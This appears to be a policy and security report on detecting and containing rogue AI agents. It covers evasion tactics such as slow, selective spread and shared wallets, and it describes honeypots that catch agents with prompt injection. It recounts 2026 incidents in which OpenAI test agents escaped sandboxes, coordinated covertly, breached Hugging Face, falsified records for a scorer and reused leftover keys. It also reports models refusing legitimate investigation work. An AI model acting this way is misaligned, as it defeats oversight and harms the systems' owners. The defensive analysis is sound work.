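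How well cutting off computing power contains AI agents depends on how many companies have to act. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that agents need computing power to survive, so cutting off an agent's supply ends it. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread over several providers and countries and pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires a secret key rather than a verified identity. In their view, central control affects how common such agents become but can't prevent them from existing. But containment depends on how common they become. If hosting companies closed accounts faster than the agents could pay for new ones, the population would shrink even if a few copies always found somewhere to run.

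The agents' money can also be a weak point. Qu and colleagues describe copies that keep separate wallets and copies that share one. Sharing helps a young population buy its next server sooner because the copies pool their savings, but anyone who controls or freezes the shared wallet can stop all further purchases.

### Agents that do both

An agent could both rent computing power and break into machines. If neither route interferes with the other, their growth rates add up. A population that would double every 2.8 days by renting alone and every two days by break-ins alone would double about every 1.2 days by doing both. With 1,000 removals a day, the containment window is 33 days for renting alone, 23 for break-ins alone, and about 12 for the combination.

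Stealing computing power and paying for it could also support each other. A copy on a stolen machine pays no rent, so if it earned $25 an hour, it could cover the losses of five rented copies that each earn $15 and cost $20. Defenders then couldn't count on unprofitable copies to die out. Money could also help a worm get started. A new worm needs a GPU before it can take over its first machine, a problem the Toronto worm left open, and an agent with a few dollars can rent one. Rented GPUs could then run the AI model for thousands of weak household devices that run only scaffolding.

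In that arrangement, the GPU accounts would be the obvious target. But if one copy still had a GPU elsewhere and access to the money, it could rent replacements for a few dollars an hour and reconnect the devices. To prevent this, the hosting companies would have to close the remaining accounts first, so several competitors would have to recognize the same customer at about the same time.

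## Recognizing an outbreak from ambiguous early signals

A hosting company that searches its customers' accounts for a rogue agent will find many that use a lot of processing power and move large files, but nearly all will belong to people doing ordinary work. The other early signs of an outbreak also have innocent explanations, or at least more familiar ones.

| Sign | Who could see it | What else could explain it |
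|---|---|---|
| Scanning traffic | Network telescopes, Internet providers | Research surveys, old worms |
| Transfers of many gigabytes | Network owners, Internet providers | Backups, people downloading AI models |
| Unexplained processor load | Machine owners, hosting companies | A faulty program, cryptocurrency mining |
| Odd accounts or payments | Hosting and payment companies | Ordinary fraud, an unusual new customer |
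| Abuse complaints | Hosting companies, Internet providers | Spam, a customer's hacked website |
| Strange activity in an AI developer's logs | The developer | A bug, an approved security test |

Overloaded machines led administrators at Berkeley to the Morris worm in 1988, while Spafford at Purdue blamed the same sign on a hardware fault.

No single organization sees all of these signs. The victim of a break-in doesn't see the payment for the server the attack came from, and the hosting company that received the payment may not see the attack. Legitimate AI agents also make rogue ones harder to pick out. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), the security company Human Security found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Agents produced a tiny share of that traffic, but their share was growing quickly.

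### Finding a worm in stray traffic

Network telescopes record every probe that reaches their unused addresses, including constant stray traffic unrelated to any new worm. An alarm that sounds whenever traffic passes a fixed level will therefore often be false. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed looking for a worm's pattern of growth instead.

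In their design, monitors across the Internet send their counts to a warning center. If stray traffic stays above an alarm level for several intervals in a row, the center starts a Kalman filter, a method that estimates the growth rate from the noisy counts and revises the estimate with each new one. A young worm grows exponentially at a steady rate, so the estimate settles near a positive number. A burst of unrelated traffic has no such trend, so the estimate keeps jumping around or settles near zero.

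Zou and colleagues tested the filter on simulated outbreaks, with monitors on about a million addresses, or one in every 4,096 on the internet. Their simulated Code Red worm started on ten of 360,000 vulnerable machines. The filter started after 128 minutes, when the worm would have infected roughly 450 machines. Its estimate settled between minutes 199 and 223, when 1 to 2 percent of vulnerable machines were infected. The filter therefore needed three to four doublings after it started to distinguish the worm from noise. At that speed, a worm takes a little over two hours to grow from 2 percent of vulnerable machines to half. In the Slammer simulation, the alarm came after 45 seconds, at 1 percent, which would leave about 50 seconds before the worm reached half.

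Early detection also allows a forecast. If defenders know the growth rate λ and the number of probes r that each copy sends per second, they can turn the scanning formula around to get the number of vulnerable machines:

N = 2³² λ / r

They would then know roughly how large the outbreak could get while it was still small.

The simulations may somewhat understate the noise. Zou and colleagues had background measurements for Code Red from only one network, which they scaled up, and they assumed the same background for Slammer because they had no data for it.

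### Slow and selective spread

Network telescopes work well against worms that probe constantly. In the Code Red simulation, the background was about 30 stray probes per minute, the alarm level was twice that, and each copy of the worm sent 358 probes per minute. If each copy of an AI agent sent only one probe per minute, it would take about 120,000 copies to set off the alarm. That would be far too late, because with a two-day doubling time, 1,000 removals a day can shrink the population only if it has fewer than about 2,885 copies.

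An agent can also spread without random probes. Zou and colleagues simulated a worm that first attacked a list of 1,000 vulnerable machines, and they assumed that the monitors would detect nothing during that phase. The filter still detected the worm at 1 to 2 percent, because the worm then switched to random scanning. Telescopes would not detect a worm that never switched.

Attackers' agents already choose targets selectively. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an agent that found its targets through a search engine for Internet-connected machines. A search for one program returned 25,209 systems in China, of which the agent sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. A network telescope, which monitors unused addresses, would probably have recorded nothing, because such a search returns only addresses with systems on them.

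Trend detection could still work with other counts, such as abuse complaints or break-ins that companies report to one another. If the filter again needs three to four doublings, it would take six to eight days for a population that doubles every two days. Defenders who first notice such a population at 100 copies, and can remove 1,000 a day, have 9.7 days in total, so they would have roughly two to four days left to respond. But complaints can also multiply because more people have started looking, and a single news story could double them overnight without any new copies.

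### How much one alert means

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose that monitoring systems examine ten million unusual events, one in 100,000 of which comes from a real outbreak. A detector flags 99 percent of the real cases and 0.1 percent of the others. A second, equally accurate detector then examines the flagged events using independent evidence.

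| | Real | Innocent | Chance that a remaining event is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| One alert | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent alerts | 98 | about 10 | about 91% |

A single alert is probably a false alarm because innocent events far outnumber real ones. If as many as one event in 1,000 were real, the same alert would have about an even chance of being real. A confirmed outbreak elsewhere makes real events more likely, so defenders should take alerts more seriously after someone else has confirmed one.

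The 91 percent figure assumes that the two alerts are independent, but many pairs of signs aren't. For example, a researcher who installs an AI model on a new server causes both a large transfer and a jump in processor load. If 10 percent of the innocent events that set off the first detector also set off the second, two alerts together mean only about a 9 percent chance of an outbreak. Signs that different organizations observe are more likely to be independent, so those organizations have good reason to share them quickly.

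According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company recognized the July 2026 attack on its systems because several security signals fitted together. It used language models to separate real signals from daily noise.

But waiting for a second signal gives the population time to grow. Suppose that the first alert comes when there are 100 copies and the second comes four days later. If the population doubles every two days, it has reached 400 copies, and defenders who can remove 1,000 a day have used four of the 9.7 days they had before it grew too large for them to shrink. If it doubles daily, it has reached 1,600 copies, and the largest population the same team can shrink at that growth rate is 1,443. The team is 91 percent sure by then that the outbreak is real, but if the population is doubling daily, they can't contain it without more capacity or slower growth.

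Defenders can often get a second signal sooner by looking for one. A hosting company could call the customer or ask whoever complained for their logs, and either could take an hour instead of four days. Some precautions are also minor enough to take after a single alert.

### Decoys for AI agents

Decoys cause fewer false alarms because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that looks worth attacking, and a honeytoken is a fake password or key that nobody should use.

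*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that Palisade's researchers put on the public Internet at ten addresses in several countries. To separate AI agents from ordinary attack programs, the researchers planted messages with instructions for any language model to do something unrelated to the attack. This technique, called prompt injection, works because models can wrongly treat text they come across as instructions. An ordinary attack program can't follow the planted instructions, but a curious person can, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type.

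In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, eight of which seemed to come from AI agents. One of these eight attackers followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent. *Hunting for AI Hackers* gives a slightly earlier count, when only one attacker had passed both the prompt test and the timing test.

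By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. It listed 14 potential agents, three of which had passed both tests. The 14 cases came from seven network addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

The first set of counts includes about one suspected agent per million attempts, a much lower rate than in the base-rate example. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of attempts would have produced about 8,000 false alarms alongside the eight suspected agents.

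The true number of agents was probably higher. Reworr and Volkov note that their servers recorded only a small part of all attacks, and that attackers may use more sophisticated methods on better-protected targets. Newer models are also harder to catch with prompt injection. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found it generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and they warn that an attempt immediately reveals the trap. They also cite a test in which an attacking agent identified well-known honeypots 19 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the time when its instructions listed specific clues to look for.

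Honeytokens can work without tricking a model into obeying instructions. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model studied a web application before any attack and planned fake pages and credentials for it. The system treated any visitor who used them, or who showed certain attack patterns, as a confirmed attacker, and a router sent that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. This cut Claude Opus 4.8's successful attacks on the real application from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. It cut successful attacks by ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, from 20 of 40 to none, although nine of the defended runs weren't valid.

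This kind of detection is fast enough to be useful because the router can respond as soon as an attacker takes the bait. In the tests, however, the router could always identify the attacker's requests. On the open Internet, an attacker could return from a different address and start again as an unknown visitor.

Neither experiment used decoys designed to attract agents looking for a place to copy themselves. Vulnerable GPU servers are scarce, so a decoy that looked like one might attract such agents sooner than an ordinary server would.

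### Whose agent is it?

Defenders who find an AI agent still have to work out whether anyone controls it, because criminals use agents too. Roh and colleagues note that ARTEX's developers released it in July 2026, and that spies and financially motivated criminals were using it by late August. Defenders who recognize the program therefore still know little about who is running it.

Unit 42's investigation shows that a human operator may leave few visible signs of involvement. According to session records the team recovered, a person gave an agent a task through a messaging app on 7 May 2026. The agent, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried to break into one kind of software, dropped those targets as not worth the effort, compared ten other product families and moved on to another. The investigators found no further instructions from the operator. To the owner of a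 target machine, the session would have looked much like the work of a rogue agent.

The investigators could see the operator's role only because the agent had accidentally put its logs and settings on an open file server. None of the agent's recorded attempts succeeded, but the operator had also carried out separate attacks by hand, which took data from three organizations.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face could say that an autonomous system had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived machines, but not which model had powered it. The company thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined their behavior over six days at OpenAI and described how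 they had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, which Hugging Face couldn't have seen from its own systems.

Even Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the attack relied on logs that the agent had left on an outside machine, and a more careful agent might not have left them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's timeline of about 17,600 actions, which investigators recovered from those logs and matched with the company's records.

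Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify the model behind an agent without access to the agent's logs. Before handing over fake credentials, their decoys ask a visitor to name its model and write a short record explaining a change. The name given is often a lie or a guess. In 32 percent of the test runs, agents gave at least one false name, and on one decoy 13 of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired Anthropic model at some point. But each model also has habits of wording that appear in the record. The researchers used both the names and the wording to identify the right model about 90 percent of the time.

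They also identified the scaffolding in 92 percent of runs, choosing among four candidates. One method is to leave a request unanswered and measure how long the agent waits before giving up, since different scaffolding has different time limits. These were laboratory tests with a small set of candidates, so accuracy against unfamiliar agents could be lower. Identifying the software also doesn't reveal who is running it, so a recognized open-weight model could be under the control of a criminal, a researcher or no one at all.

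Contacting the likely owner may settle the question sooner. The owner of a legitimate agent can explain what it is doing, and a developer whose test has gone wrong can stop it. If nobody answers, the agent could be a criminal's tool or a rogue agent, but defenders need to block the same ways in for both. The difference matters more when defenders are deciding whether to seize a central server. Seizing it might stop a botnet that a person runs through it, but it wouldn't stop copies that make their own decisions.

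### What responders need to know first

Hugging Face closed the entrances the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials while it still didn't know which model was involved. Identifying an attacker helps prevent the next attack, but Hugging Face would have needed the same repairs if the attacker had been a criminal gang.

Before starting a large clean-up, responders need to know how copies enter a machine and whether infected machines go on to attack others. The first repair for the Morris worm left another way in, and in 2017 many people at first mistook NotPetya for ordinary ransomware. A server that receives an attack on Monday and launches a similar one on Wednesday is much better evidence of an outbreak than a server that is just busy. To detect these onward attacks, Zou and colleagues recommend monitoring the traffic leaving local networks,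 because a distant network telescope misses most of what any one infected machine sends.

Responders also need a way to recognize other copies. Identifying the model is urgent if the copies all call a commercial provider, because the provider could cut them off, but it can usually wait if each copy runs its own open-weight model. A rough growth rate is enough at first, because a team that can remove 1,000 copies a day needs to know whether it has hours or weeks to act, not whether the population doubles every 40 hours or every 48.

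Attribution becomes urgent when the agents are still running on their developer's systems. Hugging Face could remove OpenAI's agents from its own machines, but only OpenAI could shut them down on OpenAI's systems. A victim that suspects an AI agent could therefore immediately send the main AI developers a description of the attack, and keep containing it while the developers search their logs.

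## How long detection and containment took in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, mostly during security tests. These incidents offer some of the first real measurements of how long people take to notice, trace and stop such agents. The July attack on Hugging Face has the most detailed record, because both the victim and the developer published timelines.

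### At Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command there at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

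The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own reconstruction. The agents were therefore active inside the production systems for at most 58 hours. The reconstruction starts earlier, at 02:28 on 9 July, because it includes two days in which the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and prepared the attack from other people's machines.

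It is less clear when Hugging Face first noticed. On Thursday, 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week." If that means Monday, it noticed 43 to 58 hours after the first data left and cut off the agents the same day.

Hugging Face's software produced warnings during the attack, but nobody acted on them in time. Accounts differ on why. According to noze, several security tools raised signals, but nothing combined them or gave them a high enough priority. Hatagale (2026), in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for the security company SecureLayer7, maintains that the software did combine the signals but then failed to page the on-call team. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Hatagale's account better, since the company says the combined signals revealed the attack. The company also changed its alerts afterwards so that a serious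 one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. A usable warning probably went unseen for part of the two days.

Narrower measures than cutting network access might have failed. The agents had set up self-restarting programs on 11 machines, and Hatagale notes that deleting the programs one at a time wouldn't have stopped them. The agents also passed instructions through more than 100 disposable addresses on public services, so blocking any one address made little difference. Removing these programs, which were not copies of the AI model, posed the same problem as removing copies would, on a smaller scale.

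The attack was already shrinking, so Hugging Face's response was not the only reason it ended. The agents carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' test runs had ended early on 12 July, and they don't know why so many stopped at once. The 58 hours therefore show how quickly the company reacted, but they are weak evidence that its response would have worked against agents that kept attacking.

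Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had done. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Zhou and Freeman later used in their replication test, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face estimated that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, though the refusals must have used up some of the time saved.

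### At OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The test machines installed software from a shared server, and agents discovered they could leave files on it. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes on the server and began to reply. On 26 May, agents used the server to get Internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block.

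An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden Internet access at around the same time, so the detection delay was close to zero. But agents kept using the server to reach outside addresses in June.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the responders correctly traced the activity to a security test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

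Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it stopped working. Responders then found the first evidence that agents controlled it. They took it offline on 5 July, 40 days after agents first used it to reach the Internet.

Agents got around the repair in less than two days. Responders put a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July and restarted the security tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the Internet again by another route. They set up a new message board the same day, and about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't known about the first board or understood what the agents' communication meant. Their staff had fixed the weakness in the server. But some of the agents ran on a model that had been in training while the first board was open, and those agents found a new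 way to do the same thing.

In this incident, nobody at OpenAI raised the alarm for 11.5 days. An alert about unusual account activity came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. That is quick for people who have to find out what an alert means, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

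Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the keys still worked. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

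### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

For a week after Hugging Face cut off the agents, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference talk, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

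The discovery also depended on luck. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to search its records.

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI publicly said its models were behind it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. A week later, OpenAI announced that the agents had also broken into four accounts on four public services, and that it would notify the services' owners directly.

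Understanding why the agents had done it took even longer. Wijk and colleagues had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months. Responders therefore have to act long before anyone can explain the agents' behavior.

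### Incidents that came to light months later

Other intrusions went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Between 10 and 40 of those days passed after OpenAI knew. (Legal deadlines for reporting are a separate matter, which belongs with the decision delay.)

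In July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found intrusions dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed that intrusions had occurred during its tests in May. Both intervals are known only to the month, and Google may have discovered the intrusions some time before confirming them.

OpenAI responded faster in September. On 20 September, an agent in training got past DNS filtering, which blocks a computer from looking up unapproved Internet addresses. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and by 25 September it had announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

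### Comparison with ordinary intrusions

Dwell time is security companies' term for the time between an intruder's entry and detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Mandiant, which Google owns, sells help with break-ins, and the cases it investigates may differ from intrusions in general.

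| Incident | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First data extracted, 11 July | Network access cut, 13 July | At most 58 hours |
| Hugging Face | Network access cut, 13 July | OpenAI identified as likely source, 20 July | 7 days |
| OpenAI's server, first escape | Internet access, 26 May | Server taken offline, 5 July | 40 days |
| OpenAI's server, second escape | Internet access, 8 July | Responders begin stopping tests, 19 July | 11.7 days |
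| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | OpenAI aware, August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | Government told, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | First intrusions, April | Found in review, July | 2 to 4 months |
| Google's tests | Intrusions, May | Google's confirmation, September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI's training run | DNS filtering bypassed, 20 September | Wider pause announced, by 25 September | 5 days or less |
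| Ordinary intrusions in 2025 (vendor's median, Kutscher) | Entry | Detection | 14 days |

Hugging Face was much faster than the median, even though it missed an alert at the weekend. The 11.5 days that passed at OpenAI before the alert of 19 July were close to the median. The Medicare, Anthropic and Google intrusions look more like espionage cases, though the agents were not necessarily hiding. An agent may do nothing that a system's owner would notice. Criminals who want a ransom eventually have to announce themselves, but an agent that reads a few files has no reason to.

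Detection and containment times probably depended more on how noisy the agents were than on how capable they were. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, yet nobody responded for about two days. A rogue agent that copied itself slowly and used each machine lightly could be closer to the Medicare case.

Discovering an intrusion late also requires that someone kept the logs. Kutscher says the standard is to keep them for 90 days and warns that this is too short, because some intruders stay for nearly 400 days. Under that standard, the operator of the Medicare portal would have had six days left to look up the access before the logs disappeared.

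The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only intrusions that somebody found. An intrusion that began in April and is still unnoticed in December has already lasted longer than any in the table, but it can't be listed. Mandiant's median also leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

Intruders have become faster, with or without AI. Criminals who break into a network often hand over access to a second group that does the real damage. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat even minor alerts as urgent, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

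### Test security or loss of control?

Vishal Misra objects that the test environments in these incidents were badly secured, and the details support him. Hatagale argues that OpenAI's test environment was never isolated, because it depended on a filtered connection. He calls the agents' behavior "reward hacking, not misalignment." Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. According to noze, the most solid lesson is about configuration rather than AI, because three ordinary configuration mistakes at Hugging Face turned a compromise into a serious incident.

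OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' most dangerous capabilities. When it later gave the models ChatGPT's instructions and scaffolding, their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test fell by up to a factor of 100.

The tests pushed agents toward cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way to cheat.

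But the agents' reasoning is hard to explain as a security problem. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked their own scores to get information for the group. OpenAI doesn't accept Hatagale's distinction either. It calls the behavior misaligned, and its review found that cheating had become more common during the model's training.

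The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check those records. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found successful fakes, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The disagreement matters for detection because a review like Anthropic's works only if the transcripts are accurate.

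Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, as critics say. But it would not have made the agents any less likely to use a way out when they found one. Closing one route at OpenAI kept them off the Internet for only 47 hours.

### Why the last step was easier than it would be in the wild

None of these agents formed a self-sustaining population. OpenAI started all of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and their number rose when it launched more tests on 10 and 11 July. A post on Schneier on Security compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab. The two incidents had similar causes but spread differently. Administrators had to remove the worm from thousands of machines with different owners, whereas OpenAI could stop its agents by stopping the tests.

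Investigators could also reconstruct the first hours of the escape because OpenAI had recorded its agents' actions and reasoning. No developer would have such records of a rogue agent running on an open-weight model.

The delays are still a rough guide to how quickly organizations notice an incident and decide how to respond. With 1,000 removals a day, the containment window is 23 days for a population that doubles every two days and 10.5 days for one that doubles daily. A response as fast as Hugging Face's would be well within both windows. OpenAI's 11.7 days would be within only the 23-day window, and the 40 days before it took its server offline would exceed both.

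OpenAI took some time to switch off even its own model. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was little used.

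## From alarm to decision

The firm that first notices an outbreak can protect only its own machines. Its warning has to reach AI developers, hosting companies and governments, and the rogue agents keep multiplying while those organizations decide what to do.

In a hypothetical example from Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*, an operator at a water utility in the American Midwest notices a control system communicating with the outside world, which it should never do. The cause could be a misconfigured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack. Before anyone sends a warning, the staff have to work out whether the reporting law covers their utility, whether the event is serious enough to be reportable, and which of them has the authority to decide. An organization that first considers these questions during an emergency can lose hours answering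 them.

The utility's managers can disconnect the control system, but they have no authority over the machine at the other end of the connection. Their lawyers may also prefer to say nothing until the facts are clear, because a report could later be used in a lawsuit.

If the traces point to a commercial AI model, its developer can cut the agent off once staff find the right account. That can be slow, as it was after the July attack on Hugging Face. The developer of an open-weight model has no account to close. A hosting company can switch off a rented server, but doing so could shut down an innocent customer's business, so its staff have a reason to ask for more evidence first.

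### Reporting deadlines

Congress hasn't passed a law on reporting AI incidents, so AI developers' duties in the United States come from state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to "frontier developers," companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's NIS2 directive and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) are broader and cover the victims of cyberattacks.

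The last column of the table shows how large a population of 100 copies would grow by the main deadline if it doubled every two days.

| Rule | Deadline | In force in December 2026? | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | 18,100 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, starts 1 January 2027 | 283 |
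| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm | Yes, for signatories | 566 |
| EU NIS2 directive | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, a month after that for a final report | Yes, through national laws | 141 |
| US CIRCIA rule | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | No | 283 |

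If a population doubles every two days and defenders notice it at 100 copies, they have 9.7 days before it grows faster than they can remove it, assuming they can remove 1,000 copies a day. A developer that took the full 15 days California allows for reporting would report more than five days too late. New York's 72-hour deadline would leave defenders almost a week, or less than a day if the copies doubled daily. Based on Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model, the fastest doubling time could be about two hours and ten minutes, so even a 24-hour deadline would allow 11 doublings.

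These are deadlines, and a developer can call someone immediately. The clocks also start at different moments. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't wait for an investigation to finish, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU Code's clock starts when a developer learns that its model was involved, which for the attack on Hugging Face would have been a week after the attack ended.

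The American definitions are a bigger problem than the deadlines. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the amended RAISE Act, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's definition matches it. A new population of rogue agents that had hurt nobody might therefore not be reportable. It could still qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The EU Code covers rogue agents better, because it lists a model copying out its own weights as a serious breach without requiring an injury.

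The laws also miss small models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the threshold, even if its developer trained it on 100 trillion tokens. California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to. Yet models of this size are the ones that have copied themselves from server to server in experiments.

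CIRCIA's reporting duties would apply to the victims regardless of which model attacked them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of about 316,000 covered organizations. But the duties begin only after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, publishes a final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline for publishing it in October 2025. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, most American companies outside specially regulated sectors can choose whether to tell CISA about a break-in.

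### Reports and orders

A report doesn't necessarily give officials the power to act on it. In California, developers report to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports on to the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets, among other things. In New York, they report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may also forward reports at its discretion. Neither law's reporting provisions let the office that receives a report order a shutdown. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Fines may lead developers to report on time, but they don't remove copies of a rogue agent.

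Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering adding kill switches to New York's law, so that someone could isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with some bipartisan support in Washington. A kill switch wouldn't stop copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded.

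Congress could also limit what states may require. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the pending FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. One of the bill's two sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

European authorities have more power to give orders. Under NIS2, national regulators can give essential organizations binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy an incident. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. But a national regulator can instruct only the organizations under its jurisdiction, and recalling a model doesn't delete the copies already running on other people's machines.

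A minister or president who receives the warning may be able to order very little. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming that a state or threat of war exists. Lawyers would have to decide during the outbreak whether a program with no country behind it could count as a threat of war.

### Who leads in the United States

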